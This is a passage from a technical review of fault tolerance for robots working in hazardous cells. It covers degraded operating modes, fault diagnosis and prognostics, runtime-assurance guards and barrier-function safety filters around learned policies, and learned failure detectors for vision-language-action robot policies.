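The list u contains the force of each thruster, τ contains the total push and turning effect that the robot needs, and B records how much each thruster contributes to them. If one of the right-hand thrusters fails, the software sets its column in B to zero and solves the equation again. The other right-hand thruster would now have to supply 20 newtons to balance the left side, which is beyond its limit. To avoid veering to the right, the submarine can use at most 15 newtons from that thruster and 7.5 from each one on the left, which gives 30 newtons in total instead of 40.

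The tracked robot has no spare track, but if its right track can no longer exceed 16 centimetres per second, the software can limit the left track to the same speed so that the robot drives straight. To turn left at 0.08 radians per second, the robot must slow its left track to 12 centimetres per second. A policy trained on the healthy robot could still control it, with this software translating the policy's commands, but only if those commands respect the new limits. If the policy keeps commanding turns that the robot can't make, the robot will leave its intended path.

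A failed arm joint is easiest to deal with once a brake has locked it. An arm needs six joints to place a tool at any position and angle, so a seven-jointed arm like the KUKA iiwa can lose one and still do much of its work, though within a smaller space. Simpler arms lose more movement. For example, if the elbow between two 40-centimetre links locks at a right angle, the hand stays 57 centimetres from the shoulder. The tracked robot could partly make up for this by driving its base forwards and backwards.

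### A ladder of degraded modes

When the remaining parts can't provide full service, the robot has to give something up. In *Development of Monitoring and Diagnostic Methods for Robots Used in Remediation*, Martin, Cavallaro and colleagues rank faults in waste-cleanup robots by what the robot can still do. After the mildest faults, it can finish its work and then go for maintenance. After more serious ones, it can't finish but may still be able to get out. After the worst, it may damage itself or its surroundings and may be unable to leave.

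The same test can order the tracked robot's modes. The triggers below are illustrative, and a real design would set them by experiment.

| Mode | Example of a trigger | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No alarm | Drives at up to 20 cm/s and uses its arm |
| Slow | Right motor has lost a fifth of its torque | Finishes the inspection at up to 10 cm/s |
| Reduced task | An arm joint has locked | Folds the arm as far as it can and only takes photographs |
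| Return | Right motor is still getting weaker | Abandons the inspection and drives out |
| Operator control | Position lost, or two diagnoses fit | Stops, then moves only on the operator's commands |
| Wait | Radio link also lost | Keeps its brakes on until the link returns |
| Final stop | Right motor dead | Cuts motor power so that a crew can pull it out by its tether |

Crestani and colleagues use a similar scale. Their robot adjusts a setting after a weak fault and switches to another way of doing the task after a medium one. After a serious fault, it asks for human help, or parks and waits if the link is down. After a fatal fault, it stops for good. The robot can return to fuller operation when a part recovers. Designers can require the part to pass a test first, to prevent the robot from flipping between modes.

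After a simulated permanent sonar failure, the delivery robot fell back to operating without obstacle avoidance until its bumper registered a collision. That would be unacceptable in a contaminated cell. A robot in a degraded mode should reduce speed or drop tasks before it disables a safety function.

Diagnosis also takes time, so the first response to a serious alarm can still be a reflex. Marzwell and Tso report that JPL's experimental robot arm stopped when a monitor detected a problem, which gave the operators a good starting point for recovery. These checks could run 200 times a second. They add that stopping can sometimes do harm. An arm that halts while pushing a part into a tight hole may keep pressing on it, so they planned a reflex that relaxes the arm.

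### Diagnosis on real machines

Martin and colleagues tested residuals on hydraulic hardware for the US Department of Energy between 1997 and 2000. They based their work on Rosie, a large wheeled robot for cleaning up radioactive waste sites. They built a test rig with an identical wheel motor and a similar hydraulic power supply, listed 13 faults and managed to introduce 11 of them. They used a model of the wheel motor to derive four combinations of commands and sensor readings that should stay steady on a healthy machine.

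The residuals clearly revealed a broken electrical winding in a control valve, a sticking valve and the loss of the speed signal. They revealed a leak in the supply line, even a fairly large one, only when the motor was idling. That is a serious gap, because Rosie stands still for much of its working time and could lose too much fluid to drive out before anybody noticed. The loss of the speed signal, by contrast, didn't show up while the motor idled, because the true speed was then close to zero. A robot that briefly tested itself both at rest and in motion would have a better chance of detecting both faults.

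The model did not include the power supply, and the residuals detected none of the faults there. Simple measurements often detected them. Motor currents showed a missing electrical phase, and a clogged filter cut the power supply's efficiency from 13% to 11%. Near the end, the researchers accidentally set the load on the wheel bearing to twice the intended value, and neither the residuals nor the raw data made the overload obvious. Martin and colleagues conclude that the technique is effective for the wheel motor, which is fair for the electrical and valve faults but too generous for the leaks.

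Diagnosis may not need to identify the broken part if the aim is only to decide when to slow down or call for help. *Robot Vitals and Robot Health* (Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou, 2022) borrows the idea of vital signs from hospitals. Its five "robot vitals" are speed, progress towards the goal, jolting, growth in the position error and laser scanner noise. The software converts each vital into a probability that the robot is in trouble, then combines them into a single probability p. The robot's health over a period is the sum of p log p, where zero is the best score.

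Ramesh and colleagues tested the score on a four-wheeled Husky robot on rough ground, on a high-friction mat and with artificial laser noise. Lower health scores went with longer journey times. The rank correlation was −0.93 in simulation and −0.77 on the real robot, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Some of this correlation is built in, because the vitals include speed and progress towards the goal. The formula is also flawed, because p log p is lowest when p is about 0.37 and rises back to zero as p approaches 1, so a robot that was certainly in trouble would score as perfectly healthy. Using p itself would avoid this. They left the step from a low score to a recovery action for later work.

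NeBula, the software a JPL-led team used in a competition for robots exploring tunnels and caves, tries to recover from faults. *An Addendum to NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2025) describes a health monitor that first restarts a faulty software component and notifies the operator if none of its remedies work. To detect a stuck robot, NeBula uses a residual test, taking a moving average of the difference between the commanded and measured speeds. The residual looks the same whether the wheels are jammed or the route planner has found no way forward, so NeBula resets the planner first. If that doesn't help, the robot tries to wiggle free, and if that fails, it waits for instructions.

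Trying the easiest remedy first is a practical substitute for fault isolation, provided a wrong guess does no harm. A wiggle is reasonable in an empty tunnel but risky beside a contaminated pipe. NeBula also has a routine for its four-legged Spot robots, which can fall on slippery or rocky ground. A fallen robot tries a set number of times to return to a sitting position. If it succeeds, it stands up and resumes exploring. Otherwise, it asks for help.

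NeBula estimates the robot's position with several redundant estimators that run in parallel, using lasers, cameras, radar, thermal images or the movement of the wheels and legs. The software checks the quality of each estimator, resets any that malfunction and combines the rest. If dust blocked the cameras' view, the radar and wheel estimators would still work.

### Faults that nobody modelled

A signature table contains only the faults its designers thought of. Crestani and colleagues consider it unrealistic to anticipate all of them, and Agha and colleagues warn that components that each handle their known faults can still fail through unexpected interactions. Stopping when no signature matches solves only part of the problem, because a fault missing from the table can produce the same pattern as a listed one and lead the robot to apply the wrong remedy, as the obstacle that confused the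 delivery robot did.

One reply is to learn normal behaviour from data and treat any departure from it as suspicious. Monitors for learned policies apply the same idea to failures in which no part is broken. *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, 2024) uses the other robots in a group as the standard. Each robot records short snippets of its speed, turning and power use. A snippet's score rises when it matches the robot's own recent behaviour and falls when it matches that of the other robots, so a high score means the robot is doing something the others are not. The software can also store snippets of confirmed faults, which speeds up later detection and helps identify the broken part.

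In simulation, swarms with this detector kept 70% to 97% of their fault-free performance on average as their motors and sensors wore out. Excluding false alarms, the software correctly identified 87% of the time whether the left motor, the right motor or both had degraded. It needed about five robots to work reliably, and false alarms increased once most of the swarm was degrading at the same time.

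A lone robot in a cell has no neighbours, but it could compare its left motor with its right one. The comparison needs no detailed model and would reveal the weakening right motor. It would fail if radiation wore out both motors at the same rate, for the same reason that the swarm's detector struggles when most robots decay together.

Another reply is to use prognostics, which means predicting when a part will fail, so that the robot can leave before it needs a perfect diagnosis. Suppose the right motor is down to 80% of its torque, is losing 5 percentage points an hour and needs 60% to climb the ramp out of the cell. The robot has four hours to get up the ramp, or two if the torque could be falling twice as fast as estimated. If the drive out takes half an hour, the robot can safely inspect for another hour and a half, even at the faster rate.

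Power use may be the best early sign of decay. *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe and Millard, 2023) simulated five tunnelling robots whose motors and digging tools gradually clogged with dust. In the model, a clogging motor draws more power to maintain its speed, and its power use nearly doubles before the robot slows noticeably. The software therefore raises an alarm when the median of the last 50 power readings exceeds a threshold, and the robot returns for maintenance.

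In *Anticipating Degradation*, O'Keeffe (2025) tested whether having a robot drive home early is better than shutting it down where it stands once it is faulty. Simulated robots collected objects in a 10-metre arena, either open or divided into corridors, while their parts wore out. Driving home worked best when robots left at 60% to 80% of their full condition. Robots that left later spent more time working badly and had a harder journey back, while those that left earlier interrupted their work too often. Robots that shut down in the field became obstacles, sometimes blocking a corridor completely.

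In ten of eleven comparisons using the learned detector, swarms whose robots drove home collected at least 64% more than swarms that shut robots down. In the eleventh, a group of five robots that relied on each other to find their positions collected 60% less. However, the detector raised its alarms at a level of wear that suited driving home but was too early for shutting down. When O'Keeffe compared driving home with shutdowns triggered by a perfect detector at the best threshold, the results for driving home in the same ten comparisons ranged from 16% worse to 50% better. Most differences were small, but the simulation replaced every abandoned robot for free, and replacements would be expensive in a real cell.

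These simulations assume that parts wear out gradually, but the encoder in the KUKA arm failed without warning. For parts like that, the accumulated radiation dose is probably a better guide than the robot's residuals to when the robot should leave.

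## The case for a simple verified controller that can override the AI

Even an accurate hardware diagnosis won't catch a policy that mistakes a reflection for open floor. Advocates of runtime assurance accept that nobody can verify such a policy, so they verify only the monitor, the backup controller and the switch between the policy and the backup. The switch must happen before the robot reaches a situation that the backup controller can't handle.

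A protective stop is the simplest example, with a whisker sensor as the monitor and the brakes as the backup. More generally, the backup can be any dependable manoeuvre, and the monitor uses the robot's motion to calculate how long the AI can safely stay in control.

### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the idea in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". His Simplex architecture switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to gain the features of the high-performance controller while keeping the safety of the high-assurance one.

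Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a program that sorts lists. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They give the fast program a time limit, prevent it from adding, deleting or altering items, and check that its output is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the output is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead. The list is always sorted in the end, even if the fast program is full of bugs.

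A robot's commands are harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is right. Sha's solution is to check where the command would lead. The guard allows the command only if the backup could still keep control from there. Boeing's 777 airliner uses a similar approach. Its normal flight software is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

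According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the guard, that the backup runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have listed. On the tracked robot, a crash in the policy's software must not freeze the guard or take up its processor time. The proof for the Safe-ROS prototype left out timing, so it would not meet Sha's standard.

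### The recoverable set

A robot can become unable to avoid an accident before it has broken any safety rule. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. The guard therefore has to keep the robot inside the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can still keep it safe.

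For a robot approaching a barrier, with full braking as the backup, the edge of this set follows from school physics. Let v be the robot's speed, τ the delay between the monitor's reading and the moment the brakes start to work, and a the deceleration they provide. The robot covers vτ during the delay. It then takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, and so covers another v²/(2a). The guard must switch to the backup when the distance d to the barrier satisfies:

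d ≤ vτ + v²/(2a) + margin

For example, a wheeled robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second in a mine tunnel, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, moves 0.30 metres during the delay and 0.56 metres while braking. The guard must therefore switch at 0.86 metres plus the margin.

The formula assumes that the speed stays constant during the delay, but a faulty policy could be making the robot accelerate. If the robot accelerated at 2 metres per second squared until the brakes took hold, it would need 1.24 metres to stop. The designers must either include the extra distance in the margin or limit the acceleration that the policy can command near obstacles.

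Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways of finding the recoverable set. Engineers can calculate it in advance, as above, but this becomes intractable for complicated machines. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre many times a second, starting from where the AI's next command would put the robot. If the simulated robot reaches a safe end point without hitting anything, the command goes through. For a ground robot, the safe end point is usually standing still, while for an aeroplane it might be circling in empty sky. The planner that produces the backup manoeuvres does not have to be verified, provided the monitor checks each manoeuvre and the robot can always follow the last one that passed.

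### Faults shrink the recoverable set

Now suppose a fault halves the mine robot's braking to 1 metre per second squared. The switching distance rises to 1.43 metres. A guard still using the old braking figure would not switch to the backup until the robot was 0.86 metres from the barrier. Without a margin, the robot would then hit the barrier at about 1.1 metres per second, more than two thirds of its original speed, even though the monitor and the backup had both worked exactly as verified.

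The guard therefore needs information about how well the robot can still brake, though not about which part has failed. This brings back some of the diagnosis that runtime assurance seemed to avoid. The robot could measure its braking at every routine stop and enter the result in the formula or the simulation. It could also slow down, since at 1.13 metres per second the old switching distance of 0.86 metres is enough even with half the braking.

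*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a verified monitor to the architecture that compares the machine's motion with a model and estimates how far the two have diverged. Control switches to a backup controller if this estimate exceeds a threshold or if the machine is about to leave its safe region. The backup can tolerate some physical damage, such as a damaged wheel that adds friction.

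The RSimplex proof requires known limits on the size of the faults and a minimum time between them. It also assumes that no sensor or actuator fails, which excludes a weak brake. RSimplex works well for changes such as extra friction, but the mine robot would still need a brake test.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Switching to full braking is abrupt, and a robot near the edge of its recoverable set may flip back and forth between controllers. One remedy is to latch the backup, so it stays in control until the robot meets a separate release condition or an operator resets it. Another is a safety filter, which adjusts the AI's command only as much as safety requires.

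Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x), where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings. The function is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter accepts only commands that satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Far from danger, h can fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall approaches zero too, so a robot that starts inside the safe region never crosses the edge. This works only if the robot's motors and brakes can always carry out at least one command that satisfies the condition.

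If the mine robot's controller instead commands its speed directly, and h is the distance to the barrier minus the margin, the condition limits the approach speed to αh. With α at 1 per second, the robot can approach at 1 metre per second when h is 1 metre, and at 0.5 metres per second when h is 0.5 metres.

To choose among the permitted commands u, the filter solves a small optimisation problem many times a second:

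minimise ‖u − u_AI‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

The filter outputs the permitted command closest to the AI's own, u_AI. Suppose the policy commands 0.8 metres per second along a tunnel wall and 0.6 metres per second towards it, and h is 0.2 metres. The filter keeps the speed along the wall unchanged and cuts the approach speed to 0.2 metres per second, so the robot continues down the tunnel instead of halting, as it would under a protective stop.

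The filter depends on the brakes, just as the switch does. With α at 1, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second has to slow down at up to 1.5 metres per second squared. Healthy brakes can do this, but the guarantee fails if they drop to half strength. Lowering α to two thirds would restore the guarantee, ignoring the delay, and the robot would then start to slow down when h is 2.25 metres instead of 1.5.

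### The record in fighter aircraft

The best evidence for runtime assurance comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it levelled its wings and pulled up. If that path comes within a buffer of the terrain on a stored map, the system carries out the manoeuvre.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft shouted three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the student's aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

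*Auto GCAS*, a page by F-16 maker Lockheed Martin, credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths, and the system can prevent 98% of such accidents. The 98% figure is a claim by one of the system's developers, but the saves are real events in which a simple backup overrode a human pilot, a controller that nobody could verify.

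The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot had warned that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the pilots' timing that they would not regard a recovery as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

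Auto GCAS must not intervene if a subsystem it relies on has failed, a requirement that would be dangerous in an unattended robot. It makes sense when there is a pilot to fly the aircraft and a wrong manoeuvre could kill them. The mine robot has no pilot, so a failure in its guard should trigger the backup, provided the backup can work without the failed part.

Auto GCAS also solves an easier problem than most robots' guards do, because terrain doesn't move and the same manoeuvre works almost everywhere. In a cluttered cell, the guard has to find the obstacles itself, and backing away from one pipe can bring the robot closer to another.

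### An aviation standard

Aviation has a published standard practice for this architecture, ASTM F3269. The first edition (2017) covered only unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems in general and presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at the design stage. That function can be an off-the-shelf product not developed to aerospace standards.

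The guard is not exempt. Its components must meet the design assurance level that a safety assessment sets, according to the scope published by the AI Standards Hub. This level is roughly aviation's counterpart of an integrity level. The practice also covers how to determine the safe boundaries and what the guard has to protect against. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the first edition followed Simplex, and the second also allowed filters. It allows for several backups, such as one for avoiding the ground and another for avoiding other aircraft. Someone must then decide which backup has priority if two dangers arise together.

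Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, whose group included staff from the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, explain the reasons for the revision. A robot builder could borrow the architecture, but complying with an aviation practice would not by itself satisfy a nuclear or mining regulator. A nuclear white paper similarly recommends putting an analysable "governor" over machine learning.

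### Filters around learned policies

Since late 2025, several groups have added barrier filters to VLAs without retraining them, mostly using π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to name the most dangerous obstacle and a detector to find it in the camera image. It then uses depth data to fit an ellipsoid around the obstacle, and the filter keeps this ellipsoid apart from a second one around the gripper. The filter takes about a third of a millisecond per step.

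Any part of a robot arm can hit something, not just the gripper. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks the obstacle as it moves. The policy, π0.5, outputs actions in half-second chunks of ten, but the filter checks each action just before the arm carries it out. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) protect the whole arm and anything it is holding.

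These three groups tested their filters in simulation on SafeLIBERO, Hu and colleagues' set of tabletop tasks with obstacles, or on a version of it with moving obstacles. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) put a filter like Hu and colleagues' on a real arm and placed an obstacle in its path.

| Filter | Test | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
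| Hu and colleagues | Simulation, still obstacles | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Agarwal | Simulation, mostly moving obstacles | 34.4% → 72.7% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Simulation, SafeLIBERO | 23.1% → 91.2% | higher than unfiltered |
| Huang and colleagues | Real arm closing a drawer | 0% → 100% | 45% → 5% |

Agarwal also ran Hu and colleagues' filter, with a different model to name the obstacle, and found collisions in 30.75% of runs, almost the same as the 31.1% with their own filter. The benchmark is strict, because moving an obstacle by more than a millimetre counts as a collision. The robot touched the obstacle in 53.9% of runs with π0.5 alone and in 13.2% with Agarwal's filter added. On a small real arm, the filter reduced the runs with contact from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16.

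Despite the mathematical guarantee, collisions still occurred in 9% to 31% of simulated runs. Hu and colleagues mainly blame perception errors, such as naming the wrong obstacle or underestimating its size. Agarwal's results suggest perception is only part of the problem. In one set of runs with moving obstacles, the collision rate was 22.4% with camera data and still 18.4% when the filter had the obstacle's exact shape and motion. The elbow and upper arm had no protection, and the filter only approximated how the arm's links would move. When the optimisation has no solution, Agarwal's software carries out the AI's original command, which may be the most dangerous option available. Hobbs and colleagues recommend having a backup controller ready for such cases.

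The filter caused a different problem in the drawer task. It pushed the arm into positions that weren't in the policy's training data, and the policy couldn't finish the task from there. Huang and colleagues largely solved this by training on demonstrations that reached the goal by varied routes. With the same number of demonstrations, the filtered π0.5 then closed the drawer in 75% to 90% of runs. On the other task, putting a sponge in a basket, the retrained policies still collided in 20% to 35% of runs without the filter, and more often when the obstacles were unfamiliar. The filter made the arm safe whichever data the policy had learned from, but the policy had to be retrained before the arm was useful.

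Huang and colleagues recorded no collisions in 240 filtered runs with familiar obstacles. This is encouraging, but it is consistent with a true rate of about one collision in 80 runs, which is far too high for the integrity levels of a protective stop.

### When the guard has the wrong information

Critics object that a guard is only as reliable as its estimate of where the robot and the hazards are. The guarantee by Hu and colleagues assumes that the ellipsoids completely enclose the gripper and the obstacle, and the one by Wilkinson and colleagues assumes that the sensors never underestimate an obstacle's extent. Radiation speckle, dust or muddy water could break either assumption. In 6 of 624 simulated runs, Agarwal's system named the wrong object as the hazard and guarded against that instead of the real one.

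Part of the reply is to widen the safety margin to cover known measurement errors. If the mine robot's true speed can be 10% higher than its sensor's reading, a reading of 1.5 metres per second could mean a true speed of 1.65. The robot would then need 1.01 metres to stop instead of 0.86, so the margin must grow by 15 centimetres. An error in the measured distance adds directly to the margin. This works only if engineers can establish a maximum for the error, which is much easier for a wheel sensor than for a model that identifies objects.

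For errors without a known limit, Hobbs and colleagues describe a failure monitor that looks for stale or implausible data and stops the guard from acting on it. The guard should also have its own sensors where possible. Some designs instead rely on the policy itself, such as the filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which uses the policy's attention to find hazards. This saves resources, but the filter could also miss an obstacle that the policy overlooks.

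The objection is strong for camera-based filters in a contaminated cell. The tracked robot should keep its whiskers and safety relay underneath any filter, because they would still work if radiation blinded every camera.

### Hazards without a simple shape

A distance formula helps little with a gas leak, a weak floor or a tether about to snag. Irregular shapes are easier to handle. Wilkinson and colleagues use depth data to map which parts of the space are occupied, then solve Poisson's equation, a standard physics equation, over the free space. The solution is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in the rest of the free space, so it can serve as h without anyone naming the obstacles or fitting simple shapes to them.

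The robot can measure some other hazards as a single number. Suppose its electronics can tolerate 100 gray, the dose rate in the cell is 10 gray per hour and the drive out takes half an hour. The robot will absorb 5 gray on the way out, so it leaves its recoverable set when its total dose reaches 95 gray, and the guard should send it home before then. A gas sensor could trigger a retreat in the same way, although the spread of gas is much harder to predict than a steady dose.

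When no such number exists, researchers can train a barrier function from data. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues did this for a robot handling an open bag whose contents could spill. Without a filter, the robot always lifted the bag and spilled the contents. A filter that switched to a backup prevented most of the lifting but hardly let the robot move the bag. The learned barrier removed the unsafe part of each command, and the robot slid the bag along the table.

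A learned barrier extends runtime assurance to hazards that nobody can write down as a formula, but it loses much of what made the guard trustworthy. The barrier worked well only when its training data included runs of the policy it was meant to filter, so a new policy might need a new barrier. The barrier is also a neural network, which engineers can't verify as they would a braking formula.

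## The case for robots that learn to detect their own failures

Many robot-learning researchers accept a monitor that nobody can verify, because a simple monitor cannot detect some failures. Suppose the tracked robot's policy has to pick up a loose bolt and drop it in a waste bin. The gripper closes just beside the bolt, moves to the bin empty and opens over it. A simple monitor would detect no fault, because every motor current matches its model, the arm stays clear of the pipes and the controller's heartbeat arrives on time.

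An engineer could catch this failure by measuring how far the fingers closed. But a VLA accepts new tasks as written instructions, and somebody would have to write such checks for every step of every task. There is also no model of correct behaviour to compare the robot with, since an arm can reach a bolt from either side, quickly or slowly. Failures are also common. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent VLAs succeed 80% to 90% of the time on tasks they have trained on and 30% to 60% of the time on new ones. The proposed remedy is to learn the warning signs from recorded runs.

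Researchers judge these detectors by the percentage of failed runs that set off an alarm and the percentage of successful runs that don't. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on an alarm threshold, is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 50% on both measures.

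### Comparing each plan with the last

Many learned policies output a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, and the robot carries out only part of it before planning again. If a chunk covers 16 steps and the robot replans after eight, steps 9 to 16 appear in two successive plans. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, treat disagreement between the two versions as a warning sign.

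Their monitor, Sentinel, does more than subtract one plan from the other. The policies it monitors generate actions partly at random, so one plan might pass a barrel on the left and the next on the right although nothing is wrong. Sentinel therefore draws a whole batch of possible plans each time and measures the distance between the two batches. If 60% of the first batch and 58% of the second pass on the left, the distance is small. If the share drops from 60% to 5%, it is large. The score is the sum of these distances over the run so far:

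η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dⱼ

Here Dⱼ is the distance at the latest replanning, and the alarm sounds when η exceeds a threshold. Adding up the distances reveals mild but persistent jitter, much as the cumulative-sum test revealed the weak motor. Unlike that test, η has no allowance and can never fall.

A policy can also fail while moving smoothly, for example by putting the bolt in the wrong bin. To catch these failures, Sentinel sends the video so far to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. The prompt includes the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and the model classifies the run as fine or failing. An alarm from either detector stops the robot.

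In one simulated test, two mobile arms closed boxes, including some with sizes outside the range in the policy's training data. Across familiar and unfamiliar boxes, the plan comparison caught 99% of the failures and raised no alarm in 94% of the successes. Detectors that only looked for unfamiliar camera images raised an alarm in every successful run with an unfamiliar box, because they treated anything new as a failure.

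The vision-language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, caught 77% of the failures in the box test. When it received a single image instead of a video, it classified every run as failing. In tests where the robot mostly stalled or drifted instead of moving erratically, the plan comparison caught 44% of the failures, but the two detectors together caught 93%. In 20 runs, a real robot pushed a chair, succeeding in 10 and failing in 10. The plan comparison caught eight of the failures and GPT-4o caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm.

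GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia and colleagues consider that acceptable because a robot that has stopped making progress rarely needs urgent help. But the tracked robot could drive 2.8 metres in that time, so a faster system would have to prevent collisions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well judge progress better.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Sentinel and most of its successors set their thresholds by conformal prediction, which uses past runs to limit the rate of false alarms. Suppose the policy has completed 99 successful runs in the conditions where it will operate. For a 5% limit, engineers take the highest score from each run and set the threshold at the 95th smallest of these 99 values.

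Now the robot makes one more successful run in the same conditions, for a total of 100 highest scores. Nothing distinguishes the new run from the old ones, so its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. The new score exceeds the threshold only if it is higher than at least 95 of the old scores, which puts it at rank 96 or above. Five of the 100 ranks qualify, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%, and ties can only lower it.

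For n successful runs and a limit of α, the engineers take the k-th smallest score, where:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. Because each score is the highest in its run, the limit applies to the whole run rather than to each check. A low limit on each check could still leave the tracked robot's operator with many false alarms in one inspection. With a conformal threshold calibrated on whole inspections, at most one successful inspection in 20 would have a false alarm.

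A 5% limit requires at least 19 calibration runs. The chair test used 10, which is too few for that limit because k would be 11 and there is no eleventh score. Even using the highest of the 10 scores as the threshold guarantees only a false-alarm rate of one in 11, or about 9%. The 5% is also an average over all the sets of runs that the engineers might have collected, so the true rate for any one set can be higher or lower. More runs reduce this variation, but even with 99, about one set in 20 would give a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is 9% or more.

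If a robot has two alarms, each with false alarms limited to 5% of successful runs, up to 10% of successful runs could set off at least one. In Sentinel, the limit covers only the plan comparison, so the vision-language model can add more false alarms. The limit also stops holding when conditions change, for example as radiation gradually adds specks to the camera image.

Conformal prediction guarantees nothing about missed failures, because the calculation uses only successful runs. A detector that gave every run the same score would never raise a false alarm or detect a failure. Agia and colleagues note that a guarantee on detection would also require data from failed runs.

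### Reading the policy's internal features

Comparing batches of plans is slow with a large policy. The VLA π0 takes about one and a half times as long to generate 10 action chunks as to generate one, and Agia and colleagues used far bigger batches with their smaller policies. Gu and colleagues therefore examined the VLA's features, the list of numbers that its last layer turns into actions.

When they plotted these features for ten simulated tasks, failing runs from different tasks clustered in the same region. One run started outside that region and entered it when the robot dropped a pot. Their detector, SAFE, is a small neural network that converts the features at each step into a number between 0 and 1. The simpler of its two versions adds these numbers up over the run. Since the total grows even in a good run, the threshold for flagging a failure also rises with time. The detector learns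 from successful and failed runs, but a person only has to label the outcome of each run, not the moment it went wrong.

The researchers trained SAFE on some tasks and tested it on others, because a policy that accepts new instructions can be given tasks the detector hasn't seen. They used three VLAs in simulation and one on a real arm, where they recorded 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks. In simulation, SAFE's average ROC-AUC was about 82% on familiar tasks and 78% on new ones. The best alternative, which compared features with stored examples, reached 74% on new tasks, and a version of Sentinel's plan comparison with 10 samples reached 65%. SAFE takes less than a millisecond per step. Its lead is modest, though, and at an ROC-AUC of 78%, a randomly chosen successful run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen failed one more than a fifth of the time.

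Gu and colleagues also tested the two methods that had done best in FAIL-Detect, an earlier comparison in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Both use a neural network to detect departures from normal data. That comparison used policies trained for a single task. With VLAs, the ROC-AUC of both methods was almost nine points lower on new tasks than on familiar ones.

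### Finding the moment of failure

A weakness of SAFE's training is that it labels every moment of a failed run "failure", even a correct grasp ten seconds before the robot drops the bolt. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) also labels whole runs, but trains the detector to find the moments relevant to the failure.

Their method, Hide-and-Seek, pairs a failed run with a successful one and compares the highest score in each. The training penalty is:

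penalty = max(0, m − s_failed + s_successful)

Here m is the desired gap between the two peaks. With m at 1, a failed run that peaks at 0.7 and a successful one that peaks at 0.4 give a penalty of 0.7. Training reduces the penalty by pushing the peaks apart, whenever they occur. An additional penalty treats the sharpest rise in the failed run's score as the start of the failure and pushes the average score after it above the average before it.

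On simulated tasks it had not trained on, the detector had a balanced accuracy of 83% with the policy OpenVLA and 89% with π0, compared with 78% and 80% for SAFE. On a real arm handling cubes, it scored 91% on new tasks and SAFE scored 80%, although SAFE did slightly better on familiar ones. When Park and colleagues gave every moment the same label in an otherwise identical detector, the score fell by about 19 points.

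These results are averages over false-alarm limits of 15%, 20% and 25%, so up to a quarter of successful inspections could end in a needless alarm. A stricter limit would make the detector slower to react and probably cause it to miss more failures.

Hide-and-Seek takes about a millisecond per step and had a balanced accuracy of 84% on the simulated tasks. On the same tasks, a vision-language model with eight billion parameters took 2.3 seconds and had a balanced accuracy of 71%. This comparison favours reading the policy's features over watching the video, at least for a vision-language model of that size with no special training.

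### Doing without recorded failures

Recording failures is expensive, and deliberately breaking things in a contaminated cell is out of the question. VLA-FAIL avoids the need for failed runs with two scores. For the first, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, measure how far the policy's features have moved from those in its own training data. In simplified form:

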